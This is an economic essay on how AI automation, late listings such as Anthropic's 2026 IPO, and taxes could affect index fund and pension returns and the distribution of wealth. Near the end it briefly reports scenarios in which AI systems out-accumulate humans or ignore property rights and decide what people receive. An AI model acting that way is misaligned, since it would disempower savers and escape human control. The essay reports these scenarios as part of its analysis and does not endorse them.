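Suppose a country's listed companies are worth 100. A private startup takes some of their customers, and their value falls to 60. The startup also finds new customers, then lists at a value of 60. The market is now worth 120, but an index fund that held all the original companies has lost 40%. It must also sell half its old shares to buy the startup at the full price. If the original companies had owned 28% of the startup, they would be worth about 77 and the fund would have lost about 23%.

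Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They divide the value of the equity in closely held companies outside finance by the total assets of nonfinancial corporations. Closely held shares do not trade on an exchange, so their value is an estimate. The ratio also rises when investors pay more for each dollar of assets, even if no company has gone private. Share valuations were also high in 2000, so higher valuations probably do not explain the whole increase. Closely held companies include family building firms and car dealers, so the 19% is certainly not all in fast-growing startups.

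If private companies as a whole earned 3 percentage points a year more than listed ones and made up 19% of corporate capital, the return on all corporate capital would be about 0.6 points higher than the return on an index fund. If they made up 50%, the gap would be 1.5 points.

Trammell and Patel expect the private share to keep rising because more and more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess and that would lose value if the details were published. Small investors therefore pay less for such a company than a large private investor who can inspect it. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people came to own nearly everything, companies would have little reason to pay for a listing to raise money from everyone else. In *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, betterthanrandom agrees that companies are staying private longer, noting that US listings have fallen sharply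 since 2021 and that the software company Databricks was still private at its Series L funding round, which raised $4 billion. But betterthanrandom doubts that ownership would become so concentrated, because voters would demand redistribution long before then.

The events of 2026 count partly against Trammell and Patel. Their example in December 2025 was Elon Musk's company xAI, which an American could not buy directly in a retirement account, but six months later its owner, SpaceX, listed its shares. Building AI may cost more than even very rich private investors can pay. But Philip Zecher, the investment chief of Michigan State University, says in Institutional Investor's *Investors See the Trillion-Dollar IPO as an Outlier, Not the Norm* that the new listings are so large "because there's more private money." On his account, companies now list later, when they are larger. Amazon was worth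 less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so ordinary shareholders received almost all of its growth.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was worth over a trillion dollars when it listed on November 19, 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and raised $93.5 billion, the largest listing on record, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Seven chip and technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The two sales covered about 11% of the company, and founders, staff and earlier investors kept the rest.

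The table compares what different buyers paid with the closing price of $121.04 on December 3.

| Buyer | Price per share | Value on December 3 of each dollar paid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with stock options, on average | $2.91 | $42 |
| Investors in the March 2025 funding round | about $5.50 | about $22 |
| Amazon, 2023 to 2026 | about $9.30 | about $13 |
| Buyers in the offering | $83 | $1.46 |
| Buyers at the first trade | $111.50 | $1.09 |

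The option price comes from *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Staff also paid for their options by accepting them as part of their salaries. Amazon's price is an average, the $18 billion it invested divided by the roughly 1.94 billion shares it held after the listing, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026). The March 2025 price is an inference from *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that early investments by the venture firm Notable Capital, the Singaporean state fund GIC and the fund manager Baillie Gifford had reached roughly 15 times their cost.

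Those investors were diluted too, but still did very well. The March 2025 round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Counting all the shares that staff and others have a right to receive, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, 24 times as much. If Notable's money grew only 15-fold, Anthropic must have increased its number of shares by around 60% in twenty months. Selling new shares costs existing owners nothing if the buyers pay a fair price and the company spends the money well.

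Index funds now face the same problem of new shares diluting existing ones. Within one week, press reports valued Anthropic at both $1.1 trillion and $1.6 trillion. The figures differ mainly because the lower one is based on about 13 billion existing shares and the higher one on about 18 billion, which includes shares not yet issued. An investor who divided Anthropic's future profits by 13 billion would overestimate earnings per share by almost 40%.

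The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and fell to $88.91 on the second, in a week when the Nasdaq index lost 10%. They reached a low of $81.91 on November 24. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that they then rose for six sessions in a row. Two weeks of prices are very weak evidence of what long-term holders will earn.

The price an index fund pays for Anthropic shares depends on which index it follows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the dates. MSCI, whose indexes many global funds follow, brought Anthropic's entry forward to November 30, so funds that bought then probably paid between $82 and $121. Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 have to buy by December 21, and if the price stayed at $121 they would pay 46% more than buyers in the offering. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its rule that a company must trade for at least 12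 months before joining the S&P 500. Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, warns American savers that an S&P 500 fund may never own Anthropic.

Nasdaq cut its waiting period for index entry from three months to 15 trading days in 2026. SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of listing there, and Parekh compares the rule to force-feeding geese because funds must buy the shares regardless of price. JPMorgan expects funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares. Six days earlier, on December 15, staff and early investors can begin selling up to 303 million shares, worth about $37 billion at the December 3 price. The bank Berenberg estimates that purchases across all indexes could exceed $19 billion in the first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

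Traders know the dates in advance and can buy first, hoping to sell to the funds at a higher price, but this does not always work. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq-100, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). Savers lose little either way. If funds with $800 billion overpaid by 10% on purchases of $12 billion, they would lose about 0.14% of their value. The funds gave up much more by not owning Anthropic when it was worth $61.5 billion.

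### Pension funds as private investors

Pension funds can buy private companies themselves, and some held shares in Anthropic before it listed. The Danish fund PKA, whose members include nurses, social workers and midwives, first invested a few million kroner two to three years before the listing and eventually invested several hundred million at most. By the end of the first day's trading, it had gained more than 2 billion kroner, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026). That is about 5,400 kroner for each of its 370,000 members. PKA manages about 500 billion kroner, so even this unusually successful investment added only about 0.4% to its assets.

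Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reported that some of the biggest US public plans also stood to gain. Many pension funds invest through venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, or private equity firms, which usually buy whole established ones. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, held an Anthropic stake worth about $25 billion at the offering price. Menlo's Matt Murphy told CNBC that the firm had returned more than $1 billion each to more than five of its investors.

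Private investment funds commonly charge 2% of the money each year plus 20% of the profit. If a fund's investments earn 15% a year for ten years, an investor who put in 100 would have 405 without fees and about 284 with them, a return of 11% a year. If the investments earned 8%, the investor would get just under 5%. Private companies therefore have to return 3 or 4 percentage points a year more than listed ones for a pension fund that pays these fees to earn the same from both.

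Studies disagree about whether private equity and venture funds beat listed shares after fees. In 2014 Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan examined nearly 1,400 US funds and found that buyout funds had beaten the S&P 500 by more than 3 percentage points a year. Venture funds beat listed shares in the 1990s but trailed them in the 2000s. Ludovic Phalippou of Oxford calculated in 2020 that private equity had returned about the same as listed shares since at least 2006. The AI boom will make recent venture returns look much better, at least for the firms that owned the right companies.

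Even good returns on private companies make a modest difference to most pensions. A fund that has 10% of its money in private companies and earns 3 percentage points more on them after fees adds 0.3 points to its total return. It would need to choose managers well every decade to keep that up.

### A few companies produce most of the gain

Choosing shares well is difficult because a small number of companies produce nearly all the wealth. Hendrik Bessembinder found in 2018 that the best 4% of listed US companies accounted for the whole gain of the US market over Treasury bills since 1926. The other 96% together only matched bills, and four out of seven shares did worse than bills over their lifetimes. He and his colleagues later studied about 64,000 shares worldwide and found that the best 2.4% of companies produced all of the $75.7 trillion in net wealth that shareholders gained between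 1990 and 2020.

This is a strong argument for a broad index fund, which always owns the winners once they have listed. A pension fund with thirty carefully chosen shares could easily own none of them and earn the same return as Treasury bills. AI may make the gains even more uneven. TEBI cites Vanguard calculations that AI-related companies other than the largest cloud providers returned 100% in the first half of 2026, well ahead of the S&P 500.

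The same unevenness is a problem for index funds if the winners list late. A fund loses nothing by missing the first years of a typical company, because the typical company does badly, but missing Anthropic's first years meant forgoing a 15-fold gain or more. Buying late helps index funds avoid many failures, but the losses they avoid are small compared with the gains they miss.

Once a winner is in the index, its profits may still take a long time to reach shareholders. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026, money they cannot also pay out as dividends or buybacks. Shareholders lose nothing by waiting if the investments earn the required return, but they lose whatever goes into investments that earn nothing. A company that would otherwise pay out 3.1% of its share price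 each year, and instead pays out 1.5% and wastes the rest, loses about 15% of its value in ten years.

Some of the spending goes from one company in the index to another. Anthropic raised about $118 billion in its offering and the accompanying private sale, and it has promised to pay Amazon and Google at least $231 billion over the coming years, mostly for computing power. An index fund that buys Anthropic shares gets part of its money back through Amazon's and Google's profits, after they pay for chips and electricity. The fund is less diversified than it looks, because all three companies would suffer if customers stopped paying for Claude.

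Shareholders also have little say in when the spending stops. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes with a minority of the shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. An index fund could not force the company to pay a dividend, and it cannot sell its shares in protest as long as Anthropic stays in the index.

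### Countries without large AI companies

An American AI system can replace workers in Copenhagen or Sydney as easily as in Chicago, but the profits go to whoever owns the shares. At the start of 2015, technology made up 1% of the UK share market and 17% of the American one, so a pension fund that held only British shares would have missed most of the computer boom. TEBI adds that these percentages exaggerate the difference, since British banks, insurers and retailers also adopt AI and many UK-listed companies earn their money abroad.

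Suppose AI raises the return on US shares to 8% a year and shares elsewhere earn 3%. The table shows the result for the worker who saves 1 unit a year for forty years, with US shares staying at 62% of the world index.

| Portfolio | Yearly return | Units at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| US shares only | 8.0% | 259 |
| World index | 6.1% | 159 |
| Half world index, half home shares | 4.6% | 108 |
| Home shares only, outside the US | 3.0% | 75 |

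Japan's GPIF holds equal amounts of Japanese and foreign shares, so it resembles the third row. Norway's fund invests only abroad and is closer to the second row.

Large, well-connected governments and pension funds elsewhere can also buy stakes in private AI companies. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC plans to keep its stake. Australians own about 1.3 million Anthropic shares, or 0.01% of the company, according to The Queenslander. The Danish pension fund PKA seems to own over twice as many, since its gain implies a stake of more than 3 million shares. The Australian figure probably leaves out shares held through global index funds, and Australian ownership will grow as those funds buy.

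Foreign shares matter more to poorer countries under full automation. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have plenty of workers whom imported machines can make more productive. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries lose that advantage, and a country's income depends on the capital its people already own. A pension fund that invests only in its home market would own companies in an economy that had stopped catching up. But a fund that invests abroad depends on foreign governments to let it take the profits home.

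### How much a broad index misses

Anthropic is close to the worst case for an index fund because it grew to over a trillion dollars before it listed, but the loss to savers was small compared with the whole market. At the offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, and Amazon and Google, which index funds already owned, held about $300 billion of that. If the US market is worth roughly $70 trillion, listing Anthropic from the start would have made an American index fund at most 1.7% richer. Part of that 1.7% is money that private investors put in, which the fund would also have had to pay.

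Index funds also own most of the companies that sell to AI developers or use their products. Trammell and Patel note that the companies that develop a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the profits it creates, and that most have gone to owners of the things people use with it. Railway owners, for example, gained less than the people whose goods the trains carried. If AI follows the same pattern, much of the profit will go to companies already in the index, although competition may force them to pass it on to their customers. Trammell and Patel also expect some of the most useful infrastructure to belong to firms that started with AI in mind, which may not be listed yet.

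Past returns on listed shares already reflect dilution and late listings, since they record what shareholders received. Dilution and late listings would therefore make a forecast based on those returns too high only if either increased. A forecast based on economic growth has to subtract their effects separately.

If the increase is large, and three companies like Anthropic reach that size outside the index every ten years, an American index fund would lose about 5% of its value each decade compared with owning everything, or half a percentage point a year. Subtracting that from the Canadian actuaries' 4.2% would leave 3.7%, and the forty-year saver would retire with 89 units instead of 100. The loss would be larger if AI let new companies displace old ones faster, because index funds would have to buy into new winners more often.

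## Who owns the shares, and how much of the return is taxed away

An index fund can earn a good return while most people get almost nothing from it, because most people own very few shares. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the listed shares that households held, according to Trammell and Patel. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

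This distribution determines who gains when income moves from wages to profits. If the economy stays the same size,

change in a household's income = amount moved per household × (its shares − its wages)

with shares and wages both measured as multiples of the national average. A household with average wages and average shares breaks even. In the earlier market-power example, 30% of national income moved from workers to investors, whose part rose from 20% to 50%. The table applies those numbers to the four groups, with national income at 100 per household. It gives every household the average wage, so that only their shareholdings differ, and treats all the investors' income as if it came from listed shares.

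| Households, by wealth | Shares held, as a multiple of the average | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54 | 1,140 | 2,730 |
| Next 9% | 4.3 | 147 | 247 |
| Next 40% | 0.15 | 63 | 38 |
| Poorer half | 0.02 | 60 | 31 |

A household in the next 40% loses two fifths of its income, and the economy would have to grow by 68% to make up the loss. If wages disappeared and investors still received half of national income, the economy would have to be over eight times its present size for that household's dividends alone to match its old income. For a household in the poorer half, the economy would have to be sixty times its present size.

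Workplace pensions can spread ownership more widely, but only defined contribution accounts pass the gain on to members. In a defined benefit plan, a share boom mainly reduces what the employer has to pay in. Denmark has large workplace funds. One of them, PKA, which covers nurses and social workers and held Anthropic shares, manages an average of about 1.35 million kroner (roughly $200,000) per member, although not all of that is in shares.

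People who save from their wages also own far more at the end of a career than at the start. At a 5% return, a worker who saves 1 unit a year has 13 units after ten years and 121 after forty. If automation ended that worker's pay after ten years, the 13 units would grow to only 54 by year forty. Trammell and Patel expect a much wider gap between generations unless parents hand over more of their wealth long before they die.

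### Why a house may not gain

Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make ordinary houses more valuable. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so buyers are mostly paying for the building and, in cities, for being near other people, rather than for the land itself. Robot factories need neither the houses nor the neighbors. Very rich people might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they would have no use for large numbers of family homes in places like Kansas City.

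Higher interest rates could also reduce house prices. If rents only keep up with inflation, a house that saves its owner 5 a year in rent is worth 100 at a 5% return, but 38 at 13%, the return in the earlier growth example. Shares fell by 57% in that example, but their dividends then grew by 6% a year, while the house's rent does not grow after inflation. Owners who stay in their homes would still have the housing they need, but a couple who planned to sell their house to pay for retirement would be much poorer.

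The forecast for housing is less certain than the figures for shares. Growiec and colleagues cite research showing that returns to land have grown significantly in recent decades. Rents could also rise if families have more money to spend on homes in the same number of pleasant towns.

### The case for a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for listed shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

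Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly through private companies that small investors cannot buy. In the past, extra machines also raised wages, which limited the gap. Under full automation they would not, and there would be little wage income to tax. A tax on natural resources could not raise enough either, because so little of national income comes from them. Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steep tax on capital that rises with wealth.

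The tax would have to be global because owners can move capital without shipping machines. They can let equipment wear out in one country and buy its replacement in another. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. At a 5% return, reinvesting all the income in the other country would double the holding there in about a decade. At a 100% return, it would take a year. Robots that need no local workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters.

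Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today. Under the saving rule, an economy in which machines earn 11% after depreciation grows by 5.3% a year. A 30% tax leaves savers with 7.7%, and growth falls to 3.1%. Over forty years, spending would rise a little over threefold instead of eightfold. Trammell and Patel want to tax large inheritances in particular, since about half of what people leave is money they saved for their own old age but did not live to spend. Taxing that money would reduce saving by less.

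### What the tax does to wages

Albrecht objects that workers would pay the tax for as long as their work still matters. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and capital receives a third of income. Without a tax, companies buy machines until the last one brings in 9% a year. If the government takes 25% of returns, savers need 5.3% before tax, so the last machine must bring in 10.3%. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and labor, companies end up with 19% fewer machines, and wages are 7% lower.

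In this example, workers lose wages worth 4.4% of the old national income and the government collects 4.0%, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of the revenue. A worldwide tax would produce the same result, because savers can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. If machines could replace workers more easily, the capital stock would shrink further and the tax would raise less.

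Albrecht's argument applies to the long run. If machines wear out by 5% a year, the capital stock takes at least four years to shrink by 19%, even if nobody replaces them, and until then existing owners pay much of the tax. The argument also assumes that savers want the same return however much they own. In the model by Moll and colleagues, savers need a higher return to hold more capital, so they would bear part of the tax. If richer people accept lower returns, as Caballero assumes, Albrecht expects workers to lose even more than in his main case.

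Once machines do all the work, a capital tax has no wages to reduce, and Trammell and Patel are right that its main drawback is slower growth. But someone starting a career today would probably spend most of it in the conditions Albrecht describes, when people still earn wages that the tax can reduce. Albrecht adds that governments could still tax consumption or land after full automation, so a capital tax would not be the only option.

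### Taxing spending first

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, side with Albrecht while people remain the main consumers, and with Trammell and Patel if AI systems start to absorb resources for their own purposes. They begin with the wage tax. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise, the most a government can collect from wages is

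maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, 26% when it receives 70%, and under 10% when it receives 90%. American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. If capital received 70% of income, they would have to tax wages at more than 80% to raise that much from wages alone.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, because these do not penalize saving. Someone who puts 100 into a fund earning 5% has 163 after ten years. With a 25% sales tax, both the 100 and the 163 buy a fifth less, so waiting still buys 63% more. A 25% tax on returns reduces the 163 to 145 and leaves the 100 unchanged, so waiting buys only 45% more.

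People who have already saved would pay the consumption tax when they spent their savings, so a new 25% tax would work like a one-time levy of 20% on existing wealth. A pension fund could keep its return assumption, but pensions that did not rise with prices would buy a fifth less. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, equivalent to a levy of 27%. Retirees who now owe income tax on their withdrawals would lose less than 27%, because the consumption tax would replace their income tax.

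They would also tax pure profit heavily, since investors would have built the same machines without it. This proposal would cost shareholders the most. In the market-power example, where shareholders gain most from automation, pure profit makes up 38 of the 50 points of national income that go to investors, so a 50% tax on it would take 19 points. In practice, governments would struggle to separate pure profit from the reward for taking risks. An investor who loses money on nine of ten startups needs a very large gain on the tenth, and a tax that took most of that gain without refunding the losses would discourage the next investment.

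In the last stage Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what it earns, so there is little human spending to tax. The government then has to tax the capital itself every year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the return on machines is 20% a year and people are less willing to postpone spending, the best tax rate rises to 11%. The rule resembles Norway's spending guideline for its oil fund.

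### How taxes change a return assumption

A tax on pension investments would directly reduce the return assumption, by an amount that depends on the tax's design. The table shows the pot of the worker who saves 1 unit a year for forty years, assuming 2% inflation. The 4.2% is the Canadian actuaries' figure for listed shares, and the 13% comes from the growth example.

| Tax on the fund | Pot at 4.2% before tax | Pot at 13% before tax |
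|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,014 |
| 25% of the return above inflation | 78 | 414 |
| 25% of the whole return, including inflation | 70 | 361 |
| 2% of the fund's value each year | 63 | 582 |

Of the three taxes, a yearly tax on wealth takes the most at ordinary returns and the least in a boom. A fund that expects to pay one should therefore worry most about automation falling short of expectations. Denmark already taxes the yearly returns on pension savings at 15.3%. Because the tax applies before inflation is subtracted, it would reduce a 4.2% real return to about 3.3%.

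Many countries instead exempt pension funds and tax pensions when people receive them. Korinek and Lockwood note that exempting the returns on retirement savings has much the same effect as a consumption tax. If a government introduced a capital tax but kept the exemption, pension funds could gain. In the example based on Albrecht's argument, the return before tax rises from 4% to 5.3%, and an exempt fund keeps all of it. A worker who saves a fixed share of pay for forty years would end up with 122 units instead of 95, after allowing for 7% lower wages, but would also have lived on those lower wages for all forty years.

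The exemption would also shift the tax to everyone else. If pension funds owned 40% of the taxable capital and nothing else changed, the government would have to tax the rest at 42% to raise as much as a 25% tax on all of it. As exempt funds bought more of the market, their advantage would shrink, and if they owned all of it, the tax would raise nothing. People with no pension savings would gain nothing from the exemption and would still earn lower wages.

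A progressive tax is also hard to apply to pension funds, because a fund can be enormous while its members are not rich. PKA's 500 billion kroner would put it in the top bracket of any wealth tax that treated the fund as one owner. To tax its 370,000 members according to their own wealth, the government would have to divide the money among them, which is easy for individual accounts but harder for a defined benefit plan, where a formula sets each member's pension.

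Tax exemptions for investors don't protect a pension fund from taxes that companies pay. If the US raised its federal corporate tax rate from 21% to the pre-2018 rate of 35%, after-tax profits would fall by 18%, unless companies passed the cost on. If investors' required return stayed the same, share prices would fall by about as much. As with an end to earnings growth, existing owners would bear a one-time loss, but actuaries would have no reason to lower the return they assume on later savings.

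### Giving everybody shares

Growiec and colleagues compare a capital tax with universal basic capital, in which each citizen receives an equal stake in companies. Under a capital tax that pays for a basic income, a few people still own the machines and the government redistributes part of the proceeds every year. The owners would always have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Universal basic capital changes who owns the machines, and its payments rise automatically with profits. It would work only if people could not sell their stakes, because otherwise ownership could become concentrated again.

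Garman proposes that large companies transfer part of their market value to a public fund. To stop them from moving abroad, the government could base each company's contribution on its domestic sales. Larsen and colleagues propose that governments auction permits to build robots and computing capacity and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat the permit auction as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because a company has to pay before it builds. They expect a tax on AI software, such as a charge for each token, to become useless in the long run as software's share of income falls toward zero.

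Giving shares to the public also dilutes an index fund's holdings. If companies gave a public fund new shares equal to 1% of the total each year for twenty years, a 4% return would fall to about 3% during the transfers and then go back to 4%. The public fund would end up with 18% of the market. A household in the poorer half of the US would own about ten times as much of the market as before, and a household in the next 40% about twice as much. The richest tenth would bear most of the cost, but a pension fund would lose the same percentage as any other shareholder, including the richest.

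Norway built its public fund from oil revenue, so it did not have to take shares from anyone. The fund holds about NOK 3.8 million for each of the country's roughly 5.6 million people, and the government can spend about NOK 114,000 per person from it each year. Countries without oil money would have to tax, borrow or take shares, and borrowing carries the risks of the Cassidy-Kaine plan. A US law passed in 2025 starts much smaller, giving each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an account that holds funds of US shares. If that $1,000 grew 4.2% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $14,500 in today's money after 65 years.

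Chen argues that cash transfers could work even if the government wasted much of the money, provided that AI raised output enough. In Chen's example of a tenfold rise in total spending, the typical household's share of that spending falls from 70% to 3.5%. The government then taxes AI owners at 30% and loses 27% of the revenue to waste. The household's share recovers to

3.5% + 0.30 × 0.73 × 96.5% = 24.6%

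of an economy ten times as large, and it spends 3.5 times as much as it did before the singularity.

Enormous growth may not be necessary. In Chen's main example, the same wasteful tax would turn the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 5%. But Chen counts only the cost of running the transfers and assumes the tax wouldn't reduce how much AI owners build. If they built less, as Albrecht expects, there would be less to share.

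### Whether the claims would be honored

These examples all assume that the saver still owns the shares at the end. The long-run record covers about 2,700 years of market history, summed across countries, and includes two total losses, in Russia and China. At that rate, a single country's market would have about a 3% chance of a total loss over a forty-year career. Governments have also taken over pension savings without abolishing share ownership. In 2008, Argentina moved its private pension funds into the state system and replaced members' accounts with a promise from the state.

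Investors who fear expropriation pay less for shares, which raises their return if it doesn't happen. If they require 4.2% on average and see a 1% chance each year of losing everything, shares must return about 5.3% in years without expropriation. A fund that invested worldwide lost only its Russian and Chinese holdings to expropriation, but spreading money across countries would not help if automation weakened property rights everywhere at once.

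Governments now have reason to protect small savers because they need people's work, taxes and votes. Under full automation, they would no longer need people's work and would lose most of the taxes on it. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this, partly because the ability to cause great destruction may remain widespread, which would give ordinary people some bargaining power. A commenter on their essay replied that this ability would make a large population a danger to the state, and that AI would make revolts easier to prevent.

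People could also keep their legal rights and still lose their share of the economy. According to the same reader, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that index funds do not capture, and that AI systems will know more than human investors about which kinds to buy. Human owners' share of capital would then fall toward zero without anybody confiscating it. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar economy, in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own much faster. Savers might not be poor, because a shrinking share of a growing total can still be worth more each year. In Growiec and colleagues' worst case, the AI ignores property rights and decides what people receive, possibly nothing.

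*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that today's shares will turn into vast fortunes, and attributes it to "a huge lack of imagination". The Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* is less worried about rule by a few rich owners, which it places in a tiny range of outcomes between annihilation and abundance. It expects ordinary people to be fine even then, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. That could be a great deal of money in a large enough economy, but a pension fund would have no legal claim to it.

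Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these outcomes are. People can make up for low returns by saving more, but if the claims failed completely, a pot of 121 units would be worth no more than a pot of 49. A trustee who feared this would gain nothing by raising contributions, but would have a reason to care about the laws and institutions that protect the fund's shares.

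## What happens to pension contributions and benefits when wages shrink

A pension can fall short even when shares earn what the actuaries assumed, because contributions come out of pay. In the forty-year example, the worker's pot reaches 121 units at a 5% return only if the job lasts all forty years. If AI takes over the job after twenty years, the pot holds 33 units at that point. With no further contributions, it grows to 88 by year forty at 5%, and it would have to earn about 6.7% a year over the second twenty years to reach 121.

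| Years of saving before the job goes | Pot at that point | Pot in year 40 at 5% | Return needed afterwards to reach 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 54 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 33 | 88 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 66 | 108 | 6.2% |

A boom could produce such returns. In the growth example, shares lost 57% of their value and then earned 13% a year. If the fall came on the day the worker lost the job, the 33 units would drop to 14 and then grow to 163. But the worker would need money to live on in the meantime, and someone who had saved a tenth of a steady wage and kept spending as before would use up the 33 units in about four years.

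State pensions shrink too. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that people who spend years out of work will get smaller Social Security benefits unless Congress changes the formula. The formula averages a worker's 35 best years and counts missing years as zero. It also replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones, which softens the loss. Someone who earned $60,000 a year for twenty years and then nothing would get about 30% less than someone who earned the same salary for 35 years.

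### Wage growth against the return on capital

A pay-as-you-go pension has a rate of return, although nobody invests the money. Suppose every generation of workers hands a tenth of its pay to the old. If total pay is 43% higher a generation later, a tenth of it is 43% higher too, and people get back 143 for every 100 they paid in. So

return on a pay-as-you-go pension ≈ growth in the number of workers + growth in pay per worker

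while a fund returns what capital earns. Paul Samuelson worked out the first of these in 1958, using a model in which young workers and old pensioners always live side by side. According to *The Design of Optimally Balanced Pay-as-you-go Social Security Systems* (2026), models of this kind have become a standard way to study state pensions. Henry Aaron made the comparison in 1966. If total wages grow faster than capital earns, a pay-as-you-go pension can make every generation better off. If they grow more slowly, workers would get more from a fund.

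The Social Security Trustees expect that from 2035 average pay will grow by 1.14% a year after inflation and the labor force by 0.1% a year. The table compares a pension under these assumptions with three alternatives.

| Type of pension | Yearly return after inflation | Pension from 100 paid in thirty years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go, trustees' forecast | 1.2% | 143 |
| Pay-as-you-go, total wages shrink by 1% a year | −1.0% | 74 |
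| Fund holding Treasury bonds, at the trustees' rate | 2.3% | 198 |
| Fund holding shares, at the Canadian actuaries' figure | 4.2% | 344 |

Funded pensions already earn higher returns than pay-as-you-go pensions, though part of the difference is the reward for risk. Automation would widen the gap because it moves income from wages to capital. A pay-as-you-go pension depends on future wages, so it adds to the risk workers already face in their jobs. A funded pension would earn more on each contribution, but those contributions also come from wages. If pay halved, either kind of pension would collect half as much at the same contribution rate.

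Switching from pay-as-you-go to a fund costs workers more during the transition. If workers earn 100 and pay 10 to today's pensioners, they could buy the same pension for themselves by investing just over 4 in shares returning 4.2%. But today's pensioners still need their 10, so workers pay about 14 until the last of those pensioners dies, after which their children pay about 4. Economists call this paying twice, and automation makes it harder. If total pay fell to 75 during the switch, the 14 would take almost 19% of it.

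A government could borrow the 10 and let workers invest their full contribution. After thirty years at 4.2%, the workers' fund would hold 34, and the government, if it paid the same rate, would owe 34. It could let the debt grow in line with wages, to 14, but would have to raise the other 20 in taxes, which is the amount by which the fund exceeds the old pension. Borrowing produces a gain only if the government pays less interest than shares earn. The Cassidy-Kaine plan depends on this difference, called the equity premium.

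### What official forecasters assume

The Social Security trustees expect workers' share of GDP to recover most of its decline. That share, which counts employees' pay and benefits plus the earnings of the self-employed, averaged 62.1% from 1969 to 2019 and was an estimated 58.0% in 2025. The trustees project 61.2% by 2035 and a roughly constant share after that. Even their pessimistic projection is 60.5%. If the share stayed at 58.0%, pay in 2035 would be about 5% lower than they expect, and Social Security would collect roughly $70 billion a year less at today's scale.

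The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) keeps its forecast of productivity growth at 1.63% a year despite the possible effects of AI. The actuaries accept that AI may speed up growth, but find no consensus on how much or for how long. Productivity grew by only 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019, and they expect any temporary boost from AI to help lift growth back to the average they already assume.

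The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, expects wider use of generative AI to contribute to faster productivity growth. It puts the gain at 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade, according to Dynan and colleagues, and still expects unemployment to fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032. In its long-run projections, Social Security's revenue stays near 4.5% of GDP until 2056. Payroll taxes slip slightly, according to CBO, because high earners' pay grows fastest and the tax applies only to earnings up to a maximum ($184,500 in 2026). The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report, which EU governments use for pension projections, also holds labor's share of output constant.

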